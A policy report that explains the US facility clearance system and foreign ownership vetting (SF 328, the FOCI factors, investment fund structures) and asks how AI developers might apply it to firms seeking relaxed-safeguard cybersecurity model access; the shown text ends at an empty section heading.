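# Facility clearances and foreign ownership mitigation as a model for vetting companies that want privileged AI security access

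## What is a facility clearance, and why compare it with access to AI security tools?

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) build safeguards into their models to block requests that would help an attacker break into computer systems. Defenders often need the same help. Companies pay penetration testers to attack their networks and report the weaknesses they find. A tester wants working attack code, as a criminal does, and the request alone may not show which of them sent it. Two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, therefore now give some customers privileged AI security access, which is permission to use a model with some of its cybersecurity safeguards relaxed.

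In April, Anthropic announced *Project Glasswing* (2026) and reported that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave the model only to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. A developer can vet about fifty organisations individually. Six months later, Anthropic opened its newer Mythos models to applicants through an enlarged *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), in which organisations can apply for any of three levels of access and individuals only for the lowest.

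Earlier in 2026, OpenAI also offered trusted access to its GPT-5.5 model on condition that customers secured their accounts against phishing. In November it introduced *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a model for finding exploitable flaws and developing fixes. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* that only a small number of approved customers would get it at first, because of concern that it could supercharge cyberattacks in the wrong hands.

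A company is harder to vet than an individual, who can show a passport. Suppose a penetration-testing firm with forty employees applies for access. It has a real office, real clients and certified testers. Last year an investment fund registered abroad bought 60 per cent of its shares. Nobody at the firm has done anything wrong, but the fund can now replace the directors, and the directors can tell the staff which targets to use the model on and who gets the results. The developer has to judge who owns the firm, who runs it, and whether it could keep the access to itself if its owner wanted to use it too. In October Anthropic gave applicants a list of the factors it weighs, and several can't be settled by checking the person who fills in the form: the risk that someone diverts the capability, the risk that someone compels the customer to hand over access, and whom the work is ultimately for.

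The United States government has made a similar judgement for decades. Before a company may work with classified information, it needs a facility clearance, which is an official finding that it is eligible. A company with foreign owners must usually accept limits on what those owners can see and decide before it gets one. Could AI developers use this kind of vetting to screen their customers, how much would it cost, and how long would it delay defenders' access?

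### The programme behind the clearance

People worried about secrets held by companies before the present system existed. Michael Thomas, who directs the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) at the National Archives, gave a Cold War example at the March 2026 public meeting of NISPPAC, the committee of officials and contractors that advises on industrial security. During the 1940s Julius Rosenberg, an inspector for the US Signal Corps, stole the design of the proximity fuse from Emerson Radio and passed it to the Soviet Union. The fuse makes a missile explode near its target without a direct hit, and Thomas traced to that theft the Soviet missile that brought down an American U-2 spy plane in 1960. Even if parts of his account are doubtful, it shows that a company better known for radios and Christmas lights held one of the most closely guarded weapons secrets of the Second World War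 because it had the contract.

Federal agencies long ran separate programmes to protect such secrets. On 6 January 1993, President George H. W. Bush replaced them with the National Industrial Security Program (NISP), under which contractors get approval to hold and protect classified information. The programme's founding text, the National Archives' *Executive Order 12829* (1993), requires contractors to protect classified information as well as the government does, but it also requires the programme to avoid "redundant, overlapping, or unnecessary requirements" because these harm the country's economic and technological interests. Officials who write the detailed rules therefore have to weigh the threat of a leak and the damage it could do against the short- and long-term costs of the safeguards, and each agency has to account for its costs every year.

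Several government bodies share responsibility for the programme. The National Security Council sets overall policy, and ISOO monitors how agencies carry it out. The Secretary of Defense is the programme's executive agent, responsible for inspecting contractors and deciding whether they are eligible. Some other agencies keep powers over their own kinds of secret, such as the Department of Energy's over nuclear weapons data. ISOO's *32 CFR Part 2004 National Industrial Security Directive* (2018), which binds the agencies, lists five "cognizant security agencies": the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

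Contractors follow a single rulebook, eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020). The manual is Part 117 of Title 32 in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. It covers every stage of a classified contract, from the first bid to termination, and applies to universities and other institutions as well as businesses.

Most companies deal with only one agency, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA). It runs the programme for the Defense Department and 35 other federal agencies, and by its own estimate it covers 90 to 95 per cent of the government's classified contracts. The Defense Department formed DCSA in 2019 by merging the body that oversaw contractors with two that investigated and judged individuals, so the same agency now vets companies and people. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the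 executive branch for Congress, reviewed DCSA's work in *Industrial Security* (2026). The latest total in that report, from a DCSA overview of November 2024, is more than 12,500 cleared facilities and 5,500 classified computer systems. A company with several sites may have several cleared facilities, so the number of companies is presumably smaller.

### Clearing a company and clearing a person

In eCFR's text of the manual, a facility clearance is an administrative determination that an entity is eligible, from a security viewpoint, for access to classified information up to a certain level. The word "facility" is slightly misleading, because the clearance applies to an organisation, which may be anything from a sole proprietor to a large corporation. The regulations also use the plainer name "entity eligibility determination". The definition of a personnel clearance is nearly the same,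 but applies to an individual.

Officials need to ask different questions about a company than about a person, though. When they vet an engineer, they ask whether the engineer is honest and careful, and whether anyone has leverage over them. When they vet a company, they also have to ask who can give the engineer orders, because an honest employee of a company with untrustworthy owners may pass on sensitive material just by following instructions.

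A facility clearance and a personal clearance cannot substitute for each other. An employee of a cleared company may see classified information only with a favourable eligibility determination of their own, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know that particular information for the job. An engineer with a Top Secret clearance who joins an uncleared start-up does not make the start-up eligible for a classified contract. However, some of a company's key management personnel must hold personal clearances before the company can have its own. Key management personnel include the senior official in charge, the officers responsible for security and for insider threats, and anyone else with a majority stake or the authority to influence how the company runs.

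The Rosenberg case shows a limit of company vetting. Examining Emerson Radio's shareholders would not have revealed a spy among the inspectors who visited its plant. Similarly, an AI developer that looked only at ownership could approve a firm with impeccable owners and still give a powerful tool to a dishonest tester who works there.

Computer systems need approval as well. DCSA's *Industrial Security (IS)* (2025) describes the agency's task as clearing facilities, personnel and the associated classified information systems, so a contractor with a cleared facility and cleared staff may still have no computer approved for classified work.

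### Permission to see and permission to store

A facility clearance makes a company eligible to see classified information, but storing that information requires a further approval. Many contractors never seek it, because their staff do the classified work at a government site or on another contractor's premises. DCSA calls these "access elsewhere" facilities. According to GAO, agency officials put their number at roughly 8,000, which would be nearly two-thirds of all cleared facilities. A special DCSA centre oversees about 5,000 of them, partly so that field staff can concentrate on companies that store classified information on site.

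Most customers for privileged AI security access look more like the "access elsewhere" group than like a company with a vault. The model stays on the developer's or a cloud provider's computers and the customer uses it over a network, so a customer that loses its approval has no copy of the model to give back. But if the model writes a working exploit for a flaw that nobody has fixed, the customer has that exploit permanently, and even a remote user is then storing something dangerous.

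Eligibility can also be narrower than a full clearance, covering only a specific contract, sponsoring agency or set of circumstances. One restricted form, like the AI case, concerns cybersecurity. The Department of Homeland Security shares classified cybersecurity information with employees of companies that own or operate critical infrastructure, such as banks and power plants, and decides which companies are eligible. ISOO describes the programme as existing only for that exchange, and under the operating manual, qualifying for it does not give a company a facility clearance that other agencies must recognise. The government therefore already vets some defenders of computer networks by a different route from the one it uses for arms manufacturers.

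### Foreign ownership, control or influence

The part of the system most obviously relevant to AI customers deals with foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). A company is under FOCI when a foreign interest has the power, whether or not it uses that power, to direct or decide matters affecting the company's management or operations in a way that could lead to unauthorised access to classified information or harm the company's performance of a classified contract. According to GAO's summary of the rule, officials consider what a foreign government could do in future as well as what it is doing now, whether directly or indirectly.

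The invented testing firm can illustrate each word of the phrase. A foreign fund that holds 60 per cent of the firm's voting shares has ownership. A fund with only 15 per cent has control if a shareholder agreement lets it appoint most of the board. A foreign customer can have influence without holding any shares. If its contract brings in most of the firm's revenue, the directors may give great weight to its wishes, even when it has no right to command anything. In real cases the three overlap, and officials can act without first deciding which word fits best.

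"Foreign interest" is just as broad. It includes foreign governments and their representatives, any business organised under another country's law, and any person who is not a citizen or national of the United States. A British pension fund is a foreign interest, and so is a Canadian engineer who has lived in Ohio for twenty years. The definition makes no exception for allies, although an investor's country may matter a great deal when officials weigh the risk.

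A company's application can therefore continue after a finding of FOCI, which is not an accusation of spying. Government policy allows foreign investment where national security permits, and the operating manual acknowledges that such investment can help keep the country's industrial base healthy. But the company must resolve the problem to the government's satisfaction, often by signing a mitigation agreement that limits what the foreign owner can see or decide.

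Congress has since extended this kind of scrutiny beyond classified work. A 2019 law requires the Defense Department to improve how it assesses and reduces FOCI risks among contractors with contracts worth more than $5 million. The law exempts most purchases of commercial products and services, but it covers contracts that need no facility clearance. This matters for the comparison with AI because it means the government considers ownership checks worthwhile even when there are no secrets to protect.

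### Where the comparison strains

An AI developer has different powers from the government and a different kind of asset to guard. After the government revokes a company's clearance, the company's staff still know what they have read. A developer can withdraw access to a model at once, and Anthropic by default retains data on what customers in its programme do, so that it can look for misuse. A mistaken approval should therefore be easier to contain, but a customer with bad intentions might need the model for only an afternoon, so how much easier depends on how fast the developer notices.

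The government also has more leverage than an AI developer because it is the buyer. A contractor that wants the work will put up with a long inquiry and even with changes to its own board. An AI developer is selling a product, so an applicant that dislikes the questions can walk away. Many of the defenders who would benefit most from the tool are small firms or volunteers who maintain free software, with no legal department to answer a long form about their investors. For its highest level of access, Anthropic reviews every organisation together with the US government, which gives the process some official weight, but that level is for the few teams that test systems such as power grids and the networks that move money between banks.

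Speed may be the hardest difference to overcome. Anthropic aims to decide applications for its basic level of access in two days and for the next level in two weeks, though heavy demand has already made it miss the two-week target. Anything a developer borrows from the clearance system has to work within similar time limits or apply only to customers whose access is dangerous enough to justify a longer wait.

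## How does a company get and keep a facility clearance?

A company needs a sponsor to get a facility clearance because it cannot apply for one itself. The sponsor must be a government agency or a contractor that already holds a clearance, and it must show that the company needs access to classified information for actual work. This rule comes from section 117.9 of the operating manual in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*. The section covers a clearance from the sponsor's first request until the company loses it.

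### Finding a sponsor

A sponsor can request a clearance for a company as early as the bidding stage if bidders must see classified information to prepare an offer. The Department of the Air Force's *National Industrial Security Program* (2026) reprints the Defense Department's instructions for the request. The sponsor should name the company, the level of clearance and the tasks that involve classified information, and attach evidence such as a contract or a request for proposals. It should also disclose anything it knows that could count against the company, such as a ban on government contracts, or state that it knows of nothing. DCSA rejects requests without enough justification. Under DCSA's *Updated Sponsorship and FCL Package Submission Procedures* (2023), a sponsor whose package is rejected has to submit a new request. If the paperwork fails later, during the clearance process, DCSA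 needs a new package but not a new sponsorship.

Some companies need a sponsor even though their staff don't need classified information to do their work. For example, a firm that repairs the air conditioning in a secure laboratory may need one if nobody can stop its engineers from seeing or overhearing classified work. A prime contractor, which deals directly with the government, needs a clearance even if only its subcontractors will see anything classified, and its clearance must be at least as high as theirs.

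Sponsorship keeps out companies with no classified work to do and confirms that someone wants the company for a specific job, but it is weak evidence of the company's character. A sponsor must pass on what it knows about the company but doesn't have to investigate further, and a prime contractor that is short of specialists has a commercial reason to judge the company favorably. The rule also forbids companies from advertising their clearances, which helps stop a clearance from becoming a general mark of quality. However, they may still advertise jobs that require a personal clearance, which hints that the company itself is cleared.

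An agency can award a contract before the company's clearance is granted, but the company gets no access to classified information until then. If the clearance would come too late for that contract, the agency can ask DCSA to continue processing the clearance for future work, as long as the company did not cause the delay and is likely to take part in classified negotiations within twelve months. Under the Air Force's supplement, contractors in the Defense Enhanced Security Program, which supports a Defense Department innovation initiative, do not need a facility clearance.

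### The eligibility tests

A sponsored company must then meet nine conditions, and it must go on meeting them for as long as it holds the clearance:

- It needs access to classified information for a legitimate purpose of the US government or a foreign government, and that access is consistent with US national security interests.
- It exists under the laws of the United States, a state, the District of Columbia, an organised US territory or a recognised American Indian or Alaska Native tribe.
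- It is in the United States or its territorial areas.
- It has a record of integrity and lawful conduct in its business dealings.
- Its three senior security officials hold personal clearances, and none of them is under a ban on government contracts.
- If it is under FOCI, the foreign influence is not so strong that granting a clearance would go against the national interest.
- It has enough cleared employees to carry out the security rules.
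- It does not pose an unacceptable risk to national security.
- It meets any other requirement for access that the responsible agency, a law or a government-wide policy imposes.

Officials can check a company's legal form and location from documents, but those facts show very little about who controls it. The invented testing firm from the previous section would pass both tests before and after the foreign fund bought 60 per cent of its shares, because selling shares does not change where a company is incorporated.

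The test of lawful conduct is vaguer. Section 117.9 lists no disqualifying offences and sets no look-back period, so a company founded last month could pass mainly because it has had no time to do anything wrong. The tests for foreign influence and unacceptable risk depend openly on the agency's judgement. The unacceptable-risk test lets officials refuse a company that has met every specific condition. This is useful when they have a well-founded worry that fits no category, but it also makes the outcome harder for an applicant to predict.

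None of the nine conditions requires officials to examine the company's ordinary employees. The company can nominate some of them for personal clearances while its own case is under way, for instance to help prepare a bid. Its clearance does not depend on theirs unless they hold one of the posts the rule requires.

Once one of the five cognizant security agencies has made a final determination that a company qualifies at the right level, the others are generally supposed to rely on it, so the company does not have to repeat the process for every agency.

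### The three required posts

Every cleared company has a senior management official, a facility security officer and an insider threat program senior official. The senior management official is an employee with ultimate authority over the facility's operations. They must stay informed about its classified work and take classified threat reports into account. They appoint the other two officials in writing but cannot delegate accountability for the facility. The facility security officer supervises everyday protective measures. The insider threat official runs a programme to gather and report signs that someone with authorised access might misuse it, deliberately or not.

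All three must normally be US citizens and hold clearances at the same level as the company. In its guidance on insider threats, DCSA (2026) also requires the third official to have the authority to manage the programme. Related companies may share one such official, but each cleared company must list that person separately, and DCSA must receive a plan for running the programme across the group. If a company processes classified information on computers at its own site, it also needs a cleared and technically competent manager for those systems.

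These appointments give the government named people to hold responsible, at least one of whom has the power to change how the company works. A junior employee with a security title could write good procedures but be unable to make the sales department follow them. In a small firm, however, the manual's text on eCFR allows one employee to hold more than one post. The same person may then supervise security and look for insider threats, and nobody else in the firm may be well placed to notice if that person is the threat.

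### Clearing or excluding other managers

The company must also submit a list of its other key management personnel for DCSA to agree to. DCSA either requires each person to hold a clearance or lets the company exclude them from access to classified information. For instance, a director who advises only on pensions may not need access, and excluding them saves the government an investigation.

To exclude someone, the company's board passes a formal resolution and sends DCSA a copy. In prescribed wording, the board affirms that the person will not need or have access to the company's classified information, that the company can effectively keep them away from it, and that the person "does not occupy a position that would enable them to adversely affect" how the company carries out classified contracts. A narrower version covers managers whom the company must exclude only from higher-level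 information, such as a director with a Secret clearance at a company that handles Top Secret material.

A company can enforce the first promise with locks, passwords and briefings. The second is sometimes harder to believe, since the person is on the list because they have a large stake or some power over management. A majority shareholder who promises not to read classified papers can still vote to replace the directors who signed the resolution. DCSA can refuse an exclusion, which is an important check, but an excluded manager does not go through the background investigation that a clearance would require, so their debts and loyalties may go unexamined.

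A company can also exclude someone temporarily when its management changes. Suppose the testing firm held a facility clearance and hired a chief executive who had never held a personal one. The board could exclude the new chief while the government investigated, provided that an employee with the right clearance could carry out the chief's security duties in the meantime. The wording for a temporary exclusion omits the promise that the person cannot affect classified contracts, which would be hard to make about a chief executive. A cleared company can therefore operate for a while under a leader whom the government has not finished checking. The company cannot do this with its facility security officer or insider threat official, who must always hold clearances.

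### Parents, branches and joint ventures

The manual defines a parent as an entity that owns a majority of another's voting securities. DCSA considers parent and subsidiary separately, and the Air Force's text requires parents at every level of the corporate structure to have either a clearance or an exclusion. If a Delaware holding company owns the testing firm and a Texas company owns the holding company, both owners need one or the other. A parent that needs a clearance must hold one at least as high as its subsidiary's. If a company has several sites, its head office must have a clearance as high as its most highly cleared site's.

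When the parent does not need access, the subsidiary's board can formally exclude it, as it would an individual manager. This stops classified papers from reaching the parent, but the parent keeps its votes. If the parent is foreign, officials must still decide under separate rules whether its influence is acceptable.

The majority threshold also excludes some owners from the definition of a parent. If two investors each hold half of a company's votes, neither is its parent. Officials must then assess each investor's influence over management, which takes more judgement than checking who owns the shares.

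A joint venture can get a clearance only if it is a legal business entity, such as a corporation or partnership. Two companies that only sign a contract to work together do not qualify. The venture also needs a classified contract or a sponsor, and employees in the required security or management posts. These conditions give the government an organisation it can inspect and people it can hold responsible, but they do not show whether the partners trust each other or how they will share what they learn.

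### Interim and limited clearances

DCSA can grant an interim facility clearance while full investigations continue. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, whether to grant one is entirely up to the responsible agency, which withdraws the interim clearance if the company can't or won't complete the process.

Interim facility clearances carry the same limits on access as temporary eligibility for individuals. A person can receive temporary eligibility only if no adverse information calls their eligibility into question. Temporary eligibility normally lasts no more than a year, and at the Secret level it does not cover nuclear weapons data, communications security material or NATO information. If officials withdraw the temporary eligibility of someone in a required post, the company must remove that person from the post or lose its interim clearance too. The person cannot appeal the withdrawal.

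This arrangement lets a company begin some work before investigators have finished, so it rests partly on the absence of known problems. The government accepts more risk to move faster and withholds some of the most sensitive material in the meantime.

Only a government agency can request a limited clearance, and only for a single, narrowly defined contract or circumstance involving its own classified information. The agency must describe a compelling need, explain why it wants a limited clearance and formally accept the risk. The limits apply to every employee, regardless of citizenship. DCSA confirms the clearance only to the requesting agency and ends the clearance once the need has passed.

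A company with a limited clearance must still pass the ordinary tests, although the manual lists limited clearances among the exceptional cases in which security officials may not have to be US citizens. A different version is for companies with unmitigated foreign influence. The formal acceptance of risk matters here because it shows which agency chose to go ahead.

### What the company must report

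A final facility clearance lasts until someone terminates or revokes it, so the government depends on reports and inspections to find out whether a company still qualifies for it.

The company must report a change of ownership or control, a new name or address, any change to its list of key managers, and any plan to close or go through bankruptcy. It must also update what it has disclosed about foreign interests. When it enters discussions that could reasonably lead to foreign ownership or control, it must give DCSA the details in writing then, before any sale. The testing firm would therefore have had to report its talks with the foreign fund while officials still had time to influence the deal.

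Companies find some of these duties hard to meet. At the March advisory committee meeting, Jane Dinkel, speaking for an industry working group on company vetting, asked DCSA to extend the deadline for reporting significant changes (Information Security Oversight Office, 2026).

A company must also report adverse information about its cleared employees, even after they leave, though it may not report rumour. It must tell DCSA about suspicious approaches to those employees and investigate any suspected loss of classified information. If it confirms a loss, it must name the people responsible in its final report and describe what it did about them. Prime contractors and subcontractors must report each other when they learn of something that casts doubt on the other's eligibility, which gives DCSA a source besides the company itself.

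These duties mostly don't cover the conduct of uncleared staff. The manual defines adverse information as information about cleared employees, and an insider as a cleared person. If an uncleared tester stole passwords from a commercial client, the company would not have to file an adverse information report. It would still have to tell the FBI about probable espionage or sabotage at any of its sites, and DCSA about attempts to break into its cleared facility.

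This gap is easier to accept in the clearance system because the company must keep uncleared staff away from classified information. A customer for privileged AI security access has no such separation between employees unless it or the developer creates one.

### Security reviews and ratings

Each cleared company inspects itself at least once a year. It examines its classified work, computer systems and insider threat programme, writes a report and keeps it for DCSA's next visit. The senior management official then certifies to the government that the inspection took place, that the other key managers know the results and that the company has corrected any problems it found.

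DCSA also conducts its own reviews, which GAO says happen every 12 or 18 months as a baseline, although DCSA sets the actual frequency. That baseline may soon change, because GAO (2026) describes a Defense Department plan from August to update the timetable according to risk. Reviewers usually announce a visit but may arrive without notice, and they can examine employees and every area or container under the company's control. They conduct some reviews remotely, including reviews of companies that keep no classified material on site.

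According to DCSA's *Security Review & Rating Process*, reviewers compare the company's internal processes with the manual, discuss how an adversary might approach that facility, and check whether the company has defences against that approach. They also check whether it has fixed weaknesses from earlier reviews. DCSA then gives one of five ratings: superior, commendable, satisfactory, marginal or unsatisfactory. The rating covers how effectively the company follows the manual, how far management supports security, how aware staff are of security, and the company's part in the wider security community. It also affects how long the company has to correct any problems.

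Reviewers first assess whether the company complies with the rules. If they find no critical or systemic vulnerabilities and no serious security issues, the company is in "general conformity" and receives at least a satisfactory rating. DCSA puts 99 per cent of facilities in this group, so very few companies receive the bottom two ratings, and a satisfactory rating alone does little to distinguish one company from another. The percentage alone doesn't show whether almost all contractors protect secrets well or reviewers seldom detect serious problems.

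The reviews also assess only how a company protects classified information, so one could earn a superior rating and still be careless with its commercial clients' passwords.

### Suspending or ending a clearance

Invalidation, the mildest of DCSA's formal sanctions, works like a suspension. The company formally keeps its clearance but cannot bid for or win new classified contracts. It may continue existing classified work if the agency that placed the contract agrees. This puts commercial pressure on the company to fix its problems without forcing the government to stop ongoing projects, but it also means that a company whose reliability is in doubt may keep working with classified information. Section 117.9 does not list grounds for invalidation, but according to GAO, certain vulnerabilities that DCSA finds in a review can lead to invalidation or revocation.

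A clearance is revoked when the company can't or won't protect classified information, or can't comply with the security rules. Administrative termination also ends a clearance, but implies no fault. DCSA can terminate a clearance after consulting the agencies involved if the company no longer needs access, or the company can request termination itself. In either case, the company must return its classified material or dispose of it as DCSA instructs. A company with an excellent record can lose its clearance because its last classified contract has ended, and it would need a sponsor again to get a new one.

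A company should have some means of objecting if DCSA denies or revokes its clearance. The Department of Defense's *DoDM 5220.32 Volume 1* (2018) required DCSA's predecessor to write procedures for notifying companies of proposed and final decisions to deny or revoke a clearance, and for handling requests for reconsideration or appeals. It also required the agency to designate the officials who may make those decisions.

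## How does the government decide that a company is under foreign influence?

A company discloses its foreign ties on Standard Form 328 (SF 328), the "Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests". The company answers nine yes-or-no questions about its owners, managers, contracts, debts and income, and sends documents to support every "yes". DCSA cannot decide on a facility clearance until it has the form. A "yes" does not disqualify the company. Officials use the answers to work out whether anyone abroad has power over the company and how much harm that power could do.

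The form has changed twice recently. On 12 May 2025, DCSA began requiring a heavily revised edition, the Department of Defense's *Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests* (2025). The current revision dates from February 2026, according to the General Services Administration's forms library entry, *Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests* (2026). The second revision probably changed little, since the questions and thresholds Jones quotes from it in *FOCI and the SF-328* match those of May 2025.

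### The nine questions

To illustrate these questions, suppose an American penetration-testing firm has 40 employees and three shareholders. Its founder, a US citizen, owns 58 per cent, a venture fund organised in the Cayman Islands owns 30 per cent, and a British security company owns 12 per cent. Unlike the testing firm in the earlier examples, this one has an American majority owner.

Each outside investor appoints one of the firm's five directors. The fund chose an American, and the British company chose one of its own executives, who is British. The shareholder agreement also lets the fund veto the choice of a new chief executive. Last year 20 per cent of the firm's revenue came from foreign clients, including 8 per cent from the British company. The firm has no foreign loans and owns no foreign businesses.

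| Question | When a company must answer "yes" | The example firm |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Owners | A foreign person owns or has subscribed to at least 5 per cent of any class of its shares or capital, directly or indirectly | Yes: the British company owns 12 per cent |
| 2. Holdings abroad | It owns at least 10 per cent of a foreign interest | No |
| 3. Managers | A foreign person is a director or holds a management post | Yes: the British director |
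| 4. Control | A foreign person has the power to choose directors or managers, or to direct any of its decisions, even if they have never used that power | Yes: the British company can appoint a director |
| 5. Agreements | It has any contract, grant, side letter or other arrangement with a foreign person | Yes: the shareholder agreement and the contracts with foreign clients |
| 6. Debts | It has any debt, liability or similar obligation to a foreign person | Probably no, as it has no foreign loans or guarantees |
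| 7. Income | In its last financial year, at least 5 per cent of its revenue or net income came from one foreign person, or at least 15 per cent from all foreign persons together | Yes to both parts: 8 per cent and 20 per cent |
| 8. Outside roles | One of its managers also works for or represents a foreign person | Yes: the British director |
| 9. Anything else | Other facts suggest that a foreign person could influence it in a way that exposes government information or harms its government work | Depends on who is behind the venture fund |

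The firm therefore answers "yes" to at least six of the nine questions, although an American owns most of it and it owes nothing to foreign lenders.

The term "foreign person" comes from the rules for government reviews of foreign investment. It includes any entity that a foreign person controls or could control, so a Delaware company may be one. Under eCFR's *Control*, control means power over an entity, whether or not it is used, and a "dominant minority" of the votes can be enough. A loan from an American bank counts under question 6 if a foreign person owns or controls the bank.

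Question 4 comes closest to the legal test of foreign influence. The example firm must answer "yes" even if the British company has always let the founder pick the directors, because the shareholder agreement still gives it the right to appoint one. The firm must then list the decisions each foreign person can make and explain whether that person can act alone or needs someone else's consent.

A foreign lender can influence a company without owning any of it, as can a large foreign customer the company relies on. The lender might hold the company's shares as collateral, convert its loan into shares, or have the right to take over operations in certain circumstances. A company with foreign debt has to disclose all such terms.

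Question 5 is the hardest to answer completely because it has no minimum. A company must make reasonable efforts to know whether its customers and suppliers are foreign, but it doesn't have to ask every one. It may summarise a large number of minor arrangements by country if they are unrelated to defence or nuclear work and bring in less than 5 per cent of its income. However, it must name every foreign supplier whose products or services it uses on government contracts, and any foreign provider of services such as recruitment, accounting or information technology.

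The official estimate is that the form takes 100 minutes on average to complete. Jane Dinkel, the industry representative who asked DCSA for more time to report changes, also asked it to narrow the question about agreements. She said companies spend months coordinating internally over irrelevant commercial arrangements, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026).

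### Tracing the beneficial owners

A shareholder register may name only a holding company, or a nominee who holds shares on someone else's behalf. Officials want to know the beneficial owner, the person or entity that ultimately owns or controls the company. The form defines the beneficial owner of shares more narrowly, as the true owner, who can vote or sell them or direct someone else to do so.

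The 2025 edition requires much more detail about these owners. *DCSA Releases Updated Standard Form 328, Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests* (Friedman, McAllister and colleagues, 2025) explains that a company must now set out the entire ownership and control structure of any entity that holds 5 per cent or more of it. The testing firm must therefore find out who owns and controls the British company, then who owns and controls those owners, and so on to the top. It must also attach the governing documents and cite the passages that give foreign investors their rights.

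The new instructions also require companies to add related smaller holdings together. If three investors from one country each own 2 per cent of a company, the company must identify all three, because together they own 6 per cent. The same applies to investors within a group of affiliated entities. This makes it harder to avoid disclosure by splitting a stake, although investors could still do so by using companies in different countries and hiding the connection between them.

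The old form had a separate question about nominee shares, which are now covered in question 1. Holland & Knight (2025) explained that DCSA wants to know which companies and individuals are behind these shares. If nominees or brokers hold 5 per cent or more of a class of voting shares without identifying the beneficial owner, the company must name each foreign institutional investor with at least that much of the voting stock. It must also report whether any investor has tried to influence its appointments or strategy, even if the attempt failed.

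The 2025 edition also cut the threshold for total foreign income from 30 per cent to 15 per cent. The testing firm, which gets 20 per cent of its income from foreign sources, would previously have answered "no" to that part of question 7.

DCSA had already requested the extra information from many contractors that filed in the previous nine to twelve months, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *New, More Comprehensive Standard Form (SF) 328 (Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests)*. The law firm also thought the form still didn't make it perfectly clear that companies must trace their whole ownership structure.

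Cleared companies did not have to file again just because the form changed. Friedman and colleagues explain that a company needs the new form when it reports a relevant change, seeks a higher clearance or renews a mitigation agreement. DCSA may therefore still be relying on older, less detailed answers from companies that have reported no changes.

### Why investment funds are difficult

The general partner of a venture capital or private equity fund manages the fund, chooses its investments and usually votes its shares. Limited partners supply most of the money and normally stay out of everyday decisions.

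Suppose a Gulf state's sovereign fund supplied 40 per cent of the Cayman fund's capital. The Cayman fund owns 30 per cent of the testing firm, so the sovereign fund has an indirect economic share of 12 per cent (40 per cent of 30 per cent).

The British company also has 12 per cent, but it votes its own shares and has a director on the board. The sovereign fund has no vote in the testing firm and may not know it exists. If the general partner alone decides how to vote the shares and when to sell them, the sovereign fund might not meet the form's definition of a beneficial owner.

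But large investors often negotiate side letters, which give them terms that other investors don't get. A side letter could entitle the sovereign fund to reports on each company in the portfolio, or to approve certain decisions. Even without one, a general partner that hopes to raise another fund has a reason to keep its largest investor happy.

The form's instructions partly address this. When ownership and control are separate, a company must show the complete structure of both and identify foreign interests of 5 per cent or more. The sovereign fund's 12 per cent is clearly above that threshold. A limited partner that supplied 10 per cent of the Cayman fund's capital would be a harder case, because its indirect share of the testing firm would be only 3 per cent. The instructions do not make it obvious whether the threshold applies to a stake in the fund or in the firm.

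In practice, DCSA seems to want the fuller answer. *FOCI Update* (2023), from the law firm White & Case, advised that DCSA expects companies to identify both general and limited partners and to disclose a foreign investor's right to send a non-voting observer to board meetings. According to Goodwin (2025), the new form requires more disclosure about the structure, governance and ownership of venture and private equity funds.

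The testing firm may not have this information, because it dealt with the fund, which may have promised its own investors confidentiality. Debevoise (2025) warns that many organisations may have to involve investors and other outsiders to complete the form accurately. A small firm has little power to make a general partner cooperate once the investment is complete, so a founder who hopes to do classified work would do better to negotiate for the information before accepting the money.

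The fund is a foreign interest because it is registered in the Cayman Islands, even if all its managers are Americans living in California. Whether it is also a "foreign person" depends partly on who controls it. The registration reveals little about who runs the fund. Officials would learn much more by finding out whether the sovereign fund can replace the general partner.

### Weighing the answers

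The percentages on the SF 328 determine only what a company must disclose. A company is under FOCI if a foreign interest has the power to direct or decide its affairs, and there is no percentage threshold for that power. Under eCFR's *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*, which applies across the government, it may be just the ability to influence the election of one director. The definition in DCSA's *Entity Vetting, Facility Clearances & FOCI* also sets no minimum shareholding.

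Officials consider eight factors together when they decide whether a company is under FOCI, whether it can have access and what protection it needs:

- any record of economic or government espionage against US targets
- any enforcement action against the company for transferring technology without permission
- the company's record of complying with US laws, regulations and contracts
- the type and sensitivity of the information it would see
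- the source, nature and extent of the foreign influence, including whether foreign interests hold a majority or a minority, at every level up to the ultimate parent
- any relevant security and information-sharing agreements between governments
- whether a foreign government owns or controls any part of the company, directly or indirectly
- anything else that shows a foreign interest could control or influence the company

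The rules don't weight these factors or set a passing score. According to the eCFR text of the manual, the factors can concern the company, its foreign investors or those investors' governments, so a company with a clean record may still face difficult questions because of what its investor's government has done.

This is why the testing firm's two 12 per cent investors could get very different treatment. The British company has more formal power than the sovereign fund, but it comes from a close ally, while the fund belongs to a government. If that government had often stolen American technology, even a right to receive quarterly reports could worry officials more than the British company's vote. The sensitivity of the work also matters, so officials would have more reason for concern if the firm's classified contract involved finding weaknesses in weapons systems than if it involved training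 staff to recognise suspicious emails.

DCSA used to focus more on the size of a foreign stake. According to White & Case, it began moving to a broader assessment of risk in 2015, and its more recent questions are connected with concerns about front companies and weaknesses in supply chains. A company could easily pass a test based on size alone without removing the danger. The founder's company would pass a rule that covered only foreign stakes of at least 50 per cent, because the founder holds 58 per cent, but the fund could still veto the founder's choice of chief executive.

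The disadvantage is that companies can't easily predict the outcome. At the March 2026 advisory committee meeting, Allyson Renzella of DCSA acknowledged a list of regional inconsistencies that industry had compiled. She said the agency wanted a consistent process but would allow different outcomes based on risk. That is reasonable if the risks differ, but an applicant may find it hard to tell whether a different outcome reflects the risk or the official who made the decision. A company that disagrees with a finding of FOCI can appeal.

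### What DCSA would ask the example firm next

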